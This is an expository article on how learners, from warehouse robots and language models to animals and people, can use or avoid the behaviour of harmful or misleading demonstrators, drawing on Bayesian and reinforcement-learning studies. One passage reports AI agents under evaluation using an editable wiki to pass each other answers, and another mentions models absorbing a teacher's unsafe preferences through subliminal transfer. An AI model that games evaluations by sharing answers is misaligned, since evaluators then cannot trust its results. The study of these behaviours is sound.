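# Learning What to Avoid from Harmful or Misleading Agents

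## The setting: learning among agents that may be harmful

Social learning is learning from the behaviour of other agents or from what happens to them. Biologists study it in fish, birds and primates, psychologists study it in people, and engineers build versions of it into robots and software. Much of this work assumes that the other agent is worth copying. *Conceptual preferences can be transmitted via selective social information use*, a field experiment on competing species of wild birds, notes that animal studies usually consider copying as the only response. But other agents can be clumsy, have different aims, or intend to mislead. A learner needs some way to recognise such agents, and some way to use what it sees them do without repeating it.

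Suppose a new wheeled robot joins ten others in a warehouse, where its job is to carry bins from the racks to the packing stations. Nine of the others take a longer route to avoid an oily ramp. The tenth drives down it, loses its grip and hits the racking at the bottom. A technician hauls it back up, and an hour later it does the same again. The new robot is the *learner*, the agent whose learning is being studied. The robots it watches are *demonstrators*, meaning any agents the learner observes, whether or not they intend to teach. The ramp is a *hazard*, a state or action that causes the learner serious loss.

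The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves through trial and reward. A *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, including its position, its load and whatever stands in front of it. An *action* is what it does there, such as braking or turning left. A *reward* is a number that scores the step, say +1 for a delivered bin and −50 for a crash. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The learner's aim, in the standard form that Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, set out, is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards,

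$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

*Occupancy* is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or on each state-action pair. If the tenth robot is on the ramp for 60 of the 2,000 time steps in a shift, its occupancy of the ramp is 3 per cent. Two policies can agree in almost every state and still have very different occupancies, because a single different turn at the top of the ramp can keep the robot in the repair bay for the rest of the morning.

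### Why learn from others at all

The new robot could learn about the ramp by driving down it, but on a physical machine that is expensive. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains a simulated four-legged robot with a controller that steps in to prevent falls, cites hardware damage and the cost of experiments as reasons to reduce falls during training. Demonstrations also save time. Osa and colleagues explain that an expert reduces the enormous amount of exploration a learner would need on its own, and theory suggests that this can reduce the number of trials exponentially.

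An animal may die from its first mistake and so never learn from it. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated 100 agents choosing among ten options, each with a payoff between 0 and 20. Up to seven of the options also carried a 50 per cent chance of death each time they were chosen. Agents initially expected a payoff of 10 from every option, and an agent that saw another die moved its estimate for the option chosen 30 per cent of the way towards −1,000. One observed death therefore lowered the estimate from 10 to −293, after which the agent would practically never choose that option.

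All the agents began as lone learners. Where some options were deadly and payoffs changed over time, evolution favoured agents that both watched their peers and inherited their parents' estimates. Inheritance alone could not teach agents which options were deadly, because parents had survived and could pass on only which options had good payoffs.

The simulation's assumptions favored social learning. Observation carried no penalty and contained no errors, and no agent had a motive to mislead. Inborn preferences for the safe options also weakened social learning's advantage. Similarly, an engineer could program the robot to stay off the ramp, but that works only for hazards someone has foreseen. When Lindström and colleagues let the deadly options change from time to time, the agents with both forms of social learning dominated whether or not inborn preferences could evolve.

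An animal can learn to avoid a predator from a companion's warning, without seeing another animal killed. Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, simulated an animal that met a predator alone half the time and beside an experienced companion the other half. The companion called out at half of the predators it spotted, and the learner found the call unpleasant from birth. A learner that ignored the predator and then heard the call came to value that response less, and the sight of the predator itself took on a negative value. A lone learner could learn only from the predator's attacks, so it learned far more slowly. Learning from calls relies on honest callers, because a false alarm would affect the learner in the same way.

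Artificial agents do not automatically learn from others. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents did not learn to rely on others when exploring alone carried no penalty. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports that agents training beside an expert in a complex game world did not do significantly better than agents training alone.

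### Four kinds of demonstrator

Nine of the ten robots are competent and share the learner's aims. When they go around the ramp, the learner should probably do the same. But a good demonstrator can still teach a bad lesson if it perceives more than the learner does. Osa and colleagues describe a person who steps around an obstacle that the watching robot cannot sense. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it where there is no obstacle.

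The robot that hits the racking is *incompetent*. It has the same task as the others but fails at it, perhaps because of a worn sensor. Its incompetence may be limited to some activities, and it could still be the best robot in the building at stacking bins.

A *competent demonstrator with different aims* is harder to spot, because nothing it does looks like a mistake. For example, a cleaning robot with gripping tracks might drive down the ramp to get at the oil, a route that suits its purposes but would be disastrous for the learner. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* that an expert for one learner may not be an expert for another. A demonstrator with a different body poses much the same problem. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment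 Mismatch* (2026) deals with demonstrations that contain motions the learning robot cannot perform. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* describes an experiment in which demonstrators played either the same game as the learners or a different one. If the demonstrators chose well for themselves, a learner in the same game did best to follow the majority of them, and a learner in the different game did best to follow the minority.

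A *deliberately misleading* demonstrator chooses its actions to make the learner draw the wrong conclusion. A rival firm's robot, fitted with special tyres, might take the ramp in full view so that others follow and crash. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, distinguishes settings where agents' motives are wholly aligned, wholly opposed or mixed, and considers the mixed ones most amenable to deception. A learner has no reason to trust agents whose motives are wholly opposed to its own, but two firms that both need clear aisles and compete for the same chargers have some reason to trust each other. One firm can abuse that trust by setting a false example or by rewarding the other's robots for the wrong behaviour.

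A demonstrator's kind can change with the learner. A second cleaning robot with tracks ought to copy the first one down the ramp.

### Copying an agent and being near it

The learner may copy the tenth robot and follow it down the ramp, or it may be standing at the bottom and be hit when that robot arrives. Refusing to imitate the robot would not prevent the collision, and a learner that keeps its distance may already have picked up a bad habit from recordings. Vehicles from competing companies, an example in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), are at risk from being close to other agents because they share the road with one another and with human drivers. Copying can also bring agents close together. *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* lists competition for the same resources as a disadvantage of social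 learning, along with outdated, irrelevant or maladaptive information.

Staying far from a bad robot has a drawback, because the learner can no longer see where the robot crashes. Agents can also benefit from others without copying them. In the 2025 game-world experiments, agents benefited somewhat from the others because they could share tools that others had crafted. Better performance around others therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned from them.

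### What the learner can see

What a learner can conclude depends on what reaches its sensors or its data set. In an example from Lind and colleagues, an animal that eats a fruit tastes something sweet, while a bystander sees at most some outward sign of the taste. Likewise, the learner in the warehouse sees at most outward signs of what each robot it watches is sensing.

| What the learner sees | In the warehouse | What remains open |
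|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Which way each robot turns at the top of the ramp | Whether the turn paid off, and for whom |
| Resulting states | A robot at the top, then the same robot at the bottom | Whether it steered there or slid |
| Outcomes | A crash, or a delivered bin | Whether the learner would fare the same |
| Signs of distress | Spinning wheels, an alarm tone | What caused the trouble |
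| Warnings | A message that the ramp is unsafe | Whether the sender is right, and honest |
| Labels | A recording that a supervisor has marked as bad | Which of its many actions was the bad one |

The available data limit which methods a designer can use, since a method that needs outcomes cannot learn from a log of actions alone. Mirzaei and colleagues use only actions, arguing that agents that belong to different companies or tutor different people will not share their rewards. Recordings of states without actions are common in robotics. When a person guides a robot's arm by hand, the recording contains the arm's positions but not the motor commands that would reproduce them. The observers in Lindström and colleagues' simulation had access to outcomes. Labels usually take someone's time to produce, so many methods try to use few or none.

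*Negative social information* is information from other agents that lowers the learner's estimate of an action, a place or a source. Seeing another agent crash clearly gives the learner such information. When the learner sees an action but not its outcome, it gets negative information only if it knows something about the agent that acted.

### How imitation passes faults on

*Imitation learning*, the most common way to use demonstrations in engineering, trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour and has no way to use negative information. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the data are pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took there. For a fixed set of actions, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, training adjusts the learner's policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. This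 loss is large wherever the policy gives a low probability to what the demonstrator did.

A little algebra shows where that leads. If $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy, the expected loss in a state $s$ splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_D}\left[-\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = H\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid s)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

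The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is, and training cannot change it. The second is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The loss falls to zero only when the two distributions are the same, so it is lowest when the learner does exactly what the demonstrator does, including crashing. The loss does not include reward. Behavioural cloning is safe if the expert acts optimally, an assumption Santana states explicitly.

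Suppose the learner in the warehouse trains on the pooled records of all ten robots. The tenth robot keeps returning to the junction after its crashes, so it passes through three times as often as each of the others and supplies three of every twelve records there. A perfect clone then takes the ramp a quarter of the time, although only one robot in ten did. Pooling can also create a fault that no demonstrator had. If half the robots pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs a single steering angle and trains on squared error learns the average and drives at the pillar.

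Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain the behaviour and then trains on that reward. But it also assumes that the demonstrations are roughly optimal, so it treats a robot's always taking the ramp as evidence that the bottom of the ramp is a good place to be.

Good demonstrators do not entirely remove the problem. Training covers only the states that the demonstrator visited, and the learner's small errors lead it into others. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) attributes this limitation to all variants of behavioural cloning. For example, a robot that has copied nine careful drivers has never seen how to brake on oil, because the only recordings that include oil come from the robot it should not copy.

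Removing the worst demonstrations from a mixed set can improve a policy significantly, according to earlier work cited in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026). *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) argues that such filtering is wasteful, but that training on everything teaches the harmful parts along with the useful ones. Filters can also miss harmful influences. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) recounts experiments in which language models picked up a biased teacher model's preferences from sequences of numbers, mainly when teacher and student shared the same base model. A learner with its own reward signal is in a better position, because it can start by imitating its source and then improve on that source by trial and error.

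Copying also happens without any training. In June 2026, AI agents being tested on OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure found a small public wiki that they could edit, and used it to pass one another answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, worked out what each agent could have seen before it wrote. A page that filled a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the choices. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, those with ten lines in the list were about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as those with one. Among pages with similar visibility, authors beyond the first few made no difference. The evidence for copying is indirect, because the logs show what was displayed but not what the agents read. Still, simple models that ignored page quality reproduced the patterns, and in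 such a population the first agents to write can influence what all later agents do.

### The choices a learner faces

According to *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning*, an efficient social learner must decide when to attend to others, whom to imitate and which information to use. The learner has more to decide when demonstrators may be harmful. When the new robot sees another robot turn down the ramp, it must first decide whether that is a reason to follow, a reason not to follow, or neither. If it then sees the crash, it must judge whether it would have suffered the same harm. It must also choose how close to the other robots to work while it delivers its bins.

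If its makers train it on recordings, they can leave out the tenth robot's recordings or use them for *avoidance learning*, which trains a policy to differ from demonstrated bad behaviour, usually while still pursuing a task. They also have to decide how to combine the bad recordings with good ones and with *unlabelled demonstrations*, which are recordings of behaviour whose quality is unknown. Some demonstrators will be wrong only some of the time, or right for a purpose the learner does not share, so discarding all their recordings would also discard what they do well.

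To decide which sources to trust, the learner must estimate each one's *reliability*, the probability that its choice or report is right for the learner in a given situation. Mirzaei and colleagues point out that early on, when advice would help most, the learner has too little experience to judge its advisers. An *audit*, a check against the truth that does not depend on the sources being judged, can help if one is available. Finally, testing must look for both failures to avoid harm and *needless avoidance*, which is staying away from something harmless because of a mistaken negative lesson. A robot that has learned to stay off every ramp in the building will never hit the racking, so a count of crashes will not reveal that most of the ramps it avoids are dry.

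## Deciding whether to copy, ignore or avoid an observed action

The new robot is waiting at the junction when another robot turns down the ramp. The new robot cannot see the bottom, so it does not know how the trip ended. The turn is a reason to follow only if the other robot would be more likely to take the ramp when it is safe for the new robot than when it is not.

### Bayes' rule for an observed choice

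Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns that comparison into a number. Suppose exactly one of two routes, the ramp and the detour, is safe for the learner. The odds that the ramp is safe (the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't) change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{chosen})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{chosen})} = \frac{P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}.$$

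The fraction just after the equals sign is the *likelihood ratio*. If the demonstrator takes the safe route with probability $r$, whichever route that is, the ratio equals $r/(1-r)$. A demonstrator with $r = 0.9$ has a ratio of 9, so a learner that thought the routes equally likely to be safe should now give the ramp a 0.9 probability of being safe. With $r = 0.5$, the ratio is 1 and the learner's estimate doesn't change. With $r = 0.1$, the ratio is 1/9, so the ramp's probability of being safe falls to 0.1 and the detour's rises to 0.9.

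An observed action is evidence against taking that action only if the demonstrator's choices are worse for the learner than random ones. Incompetence alone isn't enough. A robot whose sensor has failed completely may turn at random, and the learner should ignore its turns because doing the opposite would also be random. A robot that reliably picks the wrong route must be responding to a difference between the routes, so the learner can use its choices to work out which route to avoid.

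The same result appears in work on people paid to label data. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, describe each labeller by $\alpha$, the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and $\beta$, the probability of answering no when the truth is no. They score labellers by $(\alpha + \beta - 1)^2$, which is 0 for someone who answers at random and 1 for someone who is always right or always wrong. When they simulated ten good labellers, ten random ones and ten malicious ones, the score ranked all the random labellers last and mixed the good and malicious ones above them. Malicious labellers can rank this high because their answers are useful once someone detects the malice and flips them.

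The two numbers also show why a demonstrator's success rate can be misleading. Suppose the ramp is dry on nine days in ten, and one robot takes it every day. The robot is right 90 per cent of the time, but it would also take the ramp on an oily day, so $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0, and its choice is no evidence about today's ramp.

With more than two options, chance is lower. If one option in $K$ is right, and a demonstrator picks it with probability $r$ and otherwise picks evenly among the rest, the logarithm of the odds on the chosen option changes by

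$$\ln \frac{(K-1)\,r}{1-r},$$

which is zero at $r = 1/K$. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, use the version for four options, where the dividing line is 25 per cent. A demonstrator that finds the one safe route among ten only 20 per cent of the time is wrong four times out of five and still worth copying, if the learner knows nothing else.

The learner usually has other information as well. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) considers a learner that already favours one of two answers with probability $p$ and meets a source that gives the other. The learner should switch only if the source's reliability $r$ is greater than $p$. For example, suppose a robot that is 80 per cent sure of the detour sees a demonstrator with $r = 0.7$ take the ramp. The probability that the ramp is safe rises from 0.20 to 0.37, but this is still below 0.5, so the robot should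 take the detour.

Whether to copy also depends on the stakes. If a robot receives +1 for a delivery and −50 for a crash, and must take one of two routes, it should take the one more likely to be safe. If it can also wait, for a reward of 0, it should move only when its chance of a safe trip is above 50/51, or about 98 per cent. Very few demonstrators are reliable enough to justify following them at that threshold.

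### Revising trust after a failure

So far we have assumed that the learner knows $r$. More often it has only a rough idea of what sort of agent it is watching, and it revises that idea whenever it can check a result.

Take two actions again, one of them safe. The learner thinks the demonstrator is reliable, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, with probability 0.7. Otherwise the demonstrator is opposed, and right 10 per cent of the time. Its choice is safe with probability

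$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66,$$

so the learner should follow. Then an audit, perhaps the technician's repair log, shows that one of the demonstrator's choices was bad. A reliable demonstrator fails 10 per cent of the time and an opposed one 90 per cent, so

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.21.$$

The demonstrator's next choice is safe with probability $0.21 \times 0.9 + 0.79 \times 0.1 \approx 0.26$. The learner should now avoid whatever this demonstrator picks, because the other action is safe with probability 0.74.

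If the alternative to a reliable demonstrator is instead an ignorant one that is right half the time, the learner starts with more confidence, with a 0.78 probability that the demonstrator's choice is safe. The same failure cuts the probability that the demonstrator is reliable to about 0.32, but its next choice is still safe with probability 0.63, so the learner should keep following with less confidence. A second consecutive failure would lower the probability of a safe choice to 0.53. Further failures could not push it below 0.5, because this demonstrator is at worst random.

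The evidence is identical in both cases, so the learner's response depends on what it believes bad demonstrators are like. A small change in that belief can reverse the decision. If 70 per cent of demonstrators are reliable, 25 per cent ignorant and 5 per cent opposed, then after one failure the demonstrator's next choice is safe with probability 0.54, which slightly favours copying it. If the last two shares are 20 and 10 per cent, the probability falls to 0.47, which favours doing the opposite. Few designers could say which of those mixtures their robot will meet. Initial trust also matters. A learner that began 95 per cent sure the demonstrator was reliable, and otherwise thought it opposed, would still copy it after one failure, because the next choice would be safe with probability 0.64.

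All this depends on the audit. If the learner starts with no idea which action is safe and sees only choices, it cannot tell a reliable demonstrator from an opposed one. Either might take the detour nine times in ten, the reliable one because the detour is safe and the opposed one because the ramp is. Watching for longer can only reveal the ignorant demonstrator, whose choices are inconsistent. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) studies people in this position, who have to work out which sources lie and which report with a bias while getting varying amounts of feedback.

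Doing the opposite of what a rival does can also let the rival steer the learner. If the rival knows that the learner inverts its choices, it can take the safe route in full view to send the learner down the ramp. The learner is better off ignoring a rival that can adapt in this way.

### Rare hazards and rare good options

Suppose the learner sees another robot crash and is sure that it too would have crashed on that route. How much this helps depends on how many other routes are dangerous. The table gives the probability that a given one of the other routes is safe, when there are ten routes in total and the learner has no reason to prefer any of them.

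| What the learner has seen | One safe route in ten | One hazardous route in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A crash on one route | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| A safe trip on one route | 0 | 0.89 |

When only one of ten routes is safe, seeing a robot crash on one raises the probability that each of the other nine is safe from 0.10 to just 0.11. The learner can avoid that route but still has almost no idea which one to take. When only one route is hazardous, the same crash identifies it, and the learner can safely take any other. Seeing a robot get through identifies the safe route if there is only one, but tells the learner little if most routes are safe.

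This may partly explain why negative examples help less than one might hope in design problems, where most possible designs are poor. In a computer task where people designed virtual arrowheads, *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* (Nakawake and Kobayashi, 2022) found no reliable benefit from seeing designs worse than one's own.

The right-hand column assumes exactly one hazard. If each route instead has its own independent chance of being oily, a crash on one does not change the chance that the others are oily, so a learner that becomes less cautious about them after seeing the crash is making a mistake.

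The number of hazards also determines how often a robot must choose safely to beat chance. With one hazardous route in ten, a robot choosing at random is safe 90 per cent of the time, so one that picks a safe route 80 per cent of the time is twice as likely as a random one to pick the hazard. The route it takes is safe with probability 0.80 and each of the others with probability 0.91, so its choice is evidence against that route. A cleaning robot that heads for the oil nine times in ten is more useful to an observer, because any route it does not take has about a 99 per cent chance of being safe. Where only one route in ten is safe, even a robot that never takes the safe one raises the probability that each other route is safe only from 0.10 to 0.11.

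### Learners that follow sources they should ignore

People can be good at ignoring others when they can tell what the others want. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a treasure-hunt game played by 222 people. Each player could watch another agent take a step, for a small penalty, or move, for a larger one. The other agent knew where the useful items were but did not always want the same treasure as the player. On one map, players stopped watching after about four steps on average, when it became clear that the agent was heading for a treasure that would not help them work out their own route. A model that infers the other agent's goal and takes the penalty for watching into account predicted how long people watched, with a correlation of 0.83.

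People do less well at ignoring a source that is openly worthless. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, had 204 people choose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines. The players never saw the real results, only reports from computerised agents, and they knew in advance whether each agent told the truth 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time. There were two possible results, so reports that were true half the time carried no information. Players learned more from the more truthful agents, as they should, but they also learned from the 50 per cent agents. The instructions gave the 50 per cent figure without pointing out that it made the reports random, so some players may not have realised this.

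Language models show a stronger version of the same fault. Guo and colleagues gave a small Qwen model and a small Gemma model multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, and stated how often the source of the suggestion was right. By Bayes' rule, a source that is right 25 per cent of the time should have no effect, and a worse one should push the model away from the suggested answer. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the source's stated accuracy was zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have increased the log-odds of that answer by 5.89, but they rose by 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

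Both models could move away from an answer when told directly that it was wrong, but they failed to infer that a bad source's suggestion is a reason against it. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average effect was still positive, at 0.44, enough to raise an answer's probability from 50 to about 61 per cent. Attributing it to the user's dog had a much larger effect, of 2 or more. Larger models may behave differently.

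Training could produce this fault. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a small network to treat one source as informative and another as worthless, then rewarded it equally for following either. It came to follow the worthless source too, though less strongly. *Resist, Update, Reject* reports that the fault can be remedied by training on examples where the correct response depends on both the source's stated reliability and the model's own initial confidence. These models switched answers more readily as stated reliability rose, needed a more reliable source when they started out more confident, and kept their answer when the source was right half the time. They went by the stated reliability even when it conflicted with the source's prestige. However, the prompts stated the source's reliability, so the models did not have to estimate it themselves, which is the hardest part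 of the task.

### The socially correlated bandit

In most real settings, a learner isn't told how reliable a demonstrator is, and outcomes vary in degree. The learner then needs to know how closely the other agent's rewards match its own. Researchers study this with *bandit* tasks, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new options against returning to the best one found so far.

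Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, built a version for groups of four, the *socially correlated bandit*. Each player searches a grid where neighbouring tiles give similar rewards, and has 14 clicks, far too few to try every tile. The players' grids are different but correlated, so good tiles for one player tend to be near good tiles for the others. Players see one another's choices and rewards. Searching near another player's best tile is therefore a good idea, but a player who copies it exactly will usually miss their own best tile.

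Players moved closer to others who had just earned a lot when the correlation between grids was 0.6. The model that best matched their behaviour, *Social Generalization*, treats other people's results like one's own, but noisier. Players relied on others less than they should have, and attributed nearly four times as much noise to others' results as worked best in simulations. When Witt and colleagues cut the correlation to 0.1 without changing the instructions, a model that ignores other players fitted best.

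People in these experiments therefore used information from similar others and mostly ignored information from unrelated ones. No player faced a negative correlation, where a tile with a high reward for someone else probably has a low reward for oneself. Social Generalization could not have handled that case, because adding noise to an observation weakens its effect but never reverses it.

### SCALE: learning when to reverse the signal

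Lee, Chirkov and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues*, designed a learner that can reverse it. They call it SCALE, short for Social Correlation–Adjusted LEarning, and it rests on a *Gaussian process*, a method for estimating an unknown function from a few samples. The method treats the rewards on all the tiles as jointly normal random variables whose covariance shrinks with distance:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\lambda^2}\right).$$

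With $\lambda = 2$, the value used to generate the grids, the covariance is 0.88 between neighbouring tiles and 0.14 between tiles four apart. A good result on one tile therefore raises the estimates for its neighbours a lot but barely changes those for distant tiles. The method also gives an uncertainty for every tile, and the learner favours tiles with a high estimate, a high uncertainty or both.

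A *multi-output* Gaussian process estimates several such functions together, here one reward grid per agent. SCALE multiplies the covariance between tiles by a correlation between agents:

$$k\big((x,i),(x',j)\big) = k(x,x')\,\rho_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the rewards of agents $i$ and $j$, and $\rho_{ii} = 1$. Suppose the learner has no observations of its own and sees a peer earn one unit above average on a tile, with a noise variance of 0.1. The learner's estimate for that tile becomes

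$$\frac{\rho}{1 + 0.1},$$

which is about +0.55 for $\rho = 0.6$, zero for $\rho = 0$ and −0.55 for $\rho = -0.6$. The uncertainty falls by the same amount for the two non-zero correlations, so a peer with opposed tastes is exactly as informative as one with similar tastes. Social Generalization, with the social noise of 3 that Lee and colleagues used as standard, would give +0.24 whoever the peer was.

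SCALE has to learn $\rho$, and it begins at zero for every peer. After each trial it looks at the tiles a peer has visited and estimates the learner's rewards there twice, once from the learner's own results alone and once from the peer's results alone. It then computes the correlation $\hat r$ between the two sets of estimates, giving more weight to tiles where both are fairly certain, and moves its current value a small step towards the result:

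$$\hat\rho \leftarrow \hat\rho + 0.05\,(\hat r - \hat\rho).$$

If $\hat r$ were −0.6 on every trial, $\hat\rho$ would be −0.03 after one trial and about −0.47 after thirty. The learner therefore comes to distrust a peer gradually, rather than after one odd result.

Lee and colleagues tested this in 50,000 simulated runs of 30 trials on an 11-by-11 grid. The learner watched three peers whose rewards correlated with its own at +0.6, 0 and −0.6. A version of SCALE that knew the correlations from the start earned the most, and the version that had to learn them came second. Social Generalization did no better than a lone learner, even with its noise levels tuned separately for each peer. It treated the similar peer's results almost as its own, although their reward grids differed, and it could only discount the opposed peer's results.

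SCALE did far worse than a lone learner when the simulation gave it correlations with their signs swapped, so that it trusted the opposed peer and inverted the similar one's signals. Its performance also fell more than Social Generalization's did when that model's noise levels were reversed. Misjudging a peer does more harm to a learner that can invert a signal than to one that can only discount it, which is a good argument for starting with correlations of zero.

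The average error in the estimated correlations fell from 0.4 to about 0.2 over the 30 trials. In a second set of runs, the learner was placed with the same peers on five different grids, for 15 trials each, and carried its estimates from one grid to the next. It earned more with each grid and came closer to the version that was given the correlations. Its error at the start of each grid fell, then leveled off at about 0.25 by the fifth, probably because noise within each round kept disturbing the estimates. Lee and colleagues suggest updating trust more slowly than everything else.

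SCALE requires observing peers' rewards as well as their choices. It therefore does not have to judge their competence, because a clumsy peer with similar rewards still provides useful data when it lands on a terrible tile. But a robot that sees only which way the others turn cannot use SCALE as it stands, and a peer that could fake its rewards would corrupt the estimates. SCALE also assigns each peer a single correlation for the whole grid. A peer whose rewards are similar to the learner's for ramps but different for chargers would get an average of the two, a problem for the methods that track many sources across different situations.

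All of these results come from simulations. The next step is to test whether people who observe a peer with a correlation of −0.6 learn to search where that peer did badly, and whether they apply the lesson to a new grid. People may learn this differently from SCALE. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) shows in six experiments with 1,941 participants that people learn which social features, such as another person's success, go with reward, and adjust whom they learn from accordingly. Someone who learns that way might distrust a whole category of peers after a bad experience with one of them, whereas SCALE would judge each peer separately. The simulated peers also learned alone and kept the same tastes throughout, so it is not yet known how well SCALE works when the agents it observes are also observing it.

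## Learning from harm seen to befall others: evidence from animals and people

A robot that sees only which way other robots turn has to judge how well they choose before it can use their choices. If it also sees a crash at the bottom of the ramp, it can link the ramp to the crash directly. In *Beliefs about Others' Abilities Alter Learning from Observation*, Selbing and Olsson (2017) call this *observational associative learning* and distinguish it from copying, which helps only when the demonstrator is more likely than the learner to choose well. Observational associative learning works even when the demonstrator chooses badly, as long as the learner would have suffered the same outcome.

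In their experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two pictures. One led to a mild electric shock 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. Before each choice, participants watched a demonstrator choose between the same pictures, and heard a sound if the demonstrator got a shock.

Suppose an observer knows the two percentages but not which picture is which. A shock is four times as likely after the bad picture as after the good one, so seeing a shock multiplies the odds that the chosen picture is the bad one by four. A trial without a shock divides those odds by four. The change is equally large whichever picture the demonstrator picked, so the outcomes of a demonstrator who chooses at random are as informative as those of one who nearly always chooses well. According to Selbing and Olsson, the random demonstrator is slightly more useful, because it keeps trying both pictures.

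Participants' choices fitted this kind of learning. In the model that Selbing and Olsson preferred, each picture has a value $Q$, which changes after every outcome:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(o - Q).$$

Here $o$ is −1 for a shock and +1 for no shock, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. With $\alpha = 0.3$, seeing the demonstrator get a shock lowers a picture's value from 0 to −0.3, just as the participant's own shock would. The model includes no copying. Of the 24 models that Selbing and Olsson compared, those that learned from the demonstrator's outcomes received 92 per cent of the statistical weight.

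### Beliefs about a demonstrator's skill

People's beliefs about a demonstrator's skill made a difference in such a task, even though the skill itself should hardly matter. Selbing and Olsson told 22 of their 43 participants that the demonstrators were good at the task, and told the other 21 that the demonstrators were poor at it. In fact, every participant watched one good demonstrator, who chose the safer picture 81 per cent of the time, and one poor one, who chose it 50 per cent of the time. A program controlled both.

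The demonstrators' actual skill had no detectable effect on how well participants chose (p = 0.57), but participants who believed they were watching poor demonstrators chose the safer picture less often (p = 0.028). The paper reports this second effect as 0.044 in log-odds, but its standard error and p-value fit 0.44, which would mean that describing the demonstrators favourably multiplied the odds of choosing the safer picture by about 1.6.

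Selbing and Olsson think that people pay less attention to someone they believe to be unskilled. Participants in the "poor" group were worse at estimating how many shocks the demonstrators had received, and people did worse in blocks where their estimates were less accurate. In the "good" group, pupils widened more just before the demonstrator chose, a sign of attention. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because several results only just reach significance and the eye-tracking data come from 36 people. Still, the explanation makes sense, since people may see little reason to watch someone they wouldn't copy, even though that person's mistakes are just as useful.

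Witt, Palminteri and Wu (2025), in *Flexibly biased learning rates in social learning*, found that actual skill can matter too. Their 97 participants watched a demonstrator choose between two mines eight times and review each result as good or bad, then made one choice themselves. Participants did worse after watching a poor demonstrator. Witt and colleagues regard every demonstrator as providing the same amount of information, and conclude that people struggle to learn from an incompetent demonstrator's mistakes.

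But how useful eight reviews are depends on what they cover. A very poor demonstrator rarely left the worse mine, so the observer learned little about the better one. In one version of the game, even the worse mine paid off 70 to 79 per cent of the time. An observer who saw mostly good reviews of it had to realise that the other mine was probably better still, and the demonstrator's skill mattered more in this version. By contrast, Selbing and Olsson's poor demonstrator tried both pictures equally often, and their participants could also learn from their own results. A demonstrator who makes varied mistakes is easier to learn from than one who repeats the same mistake.

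### Another's error and one's own

Monkeys can learn more from another monkey's error than from their own, though the two should be equally informative if only outcomes count. In *Social Learning as a Way to Overcome Choice-Induced Preferences?*, Monfardini, Gaveau and colleagues (2012) presented six rhesus macaques with pairs of objects. On the first encounter with a pair, the monkey either chose for itself or watched another monkey choose, and the experimenters fixed the result by hiding sweets under both objects or neither. On the second encounter, only one object hid a sweet, and they measured how often the monkey chose it.

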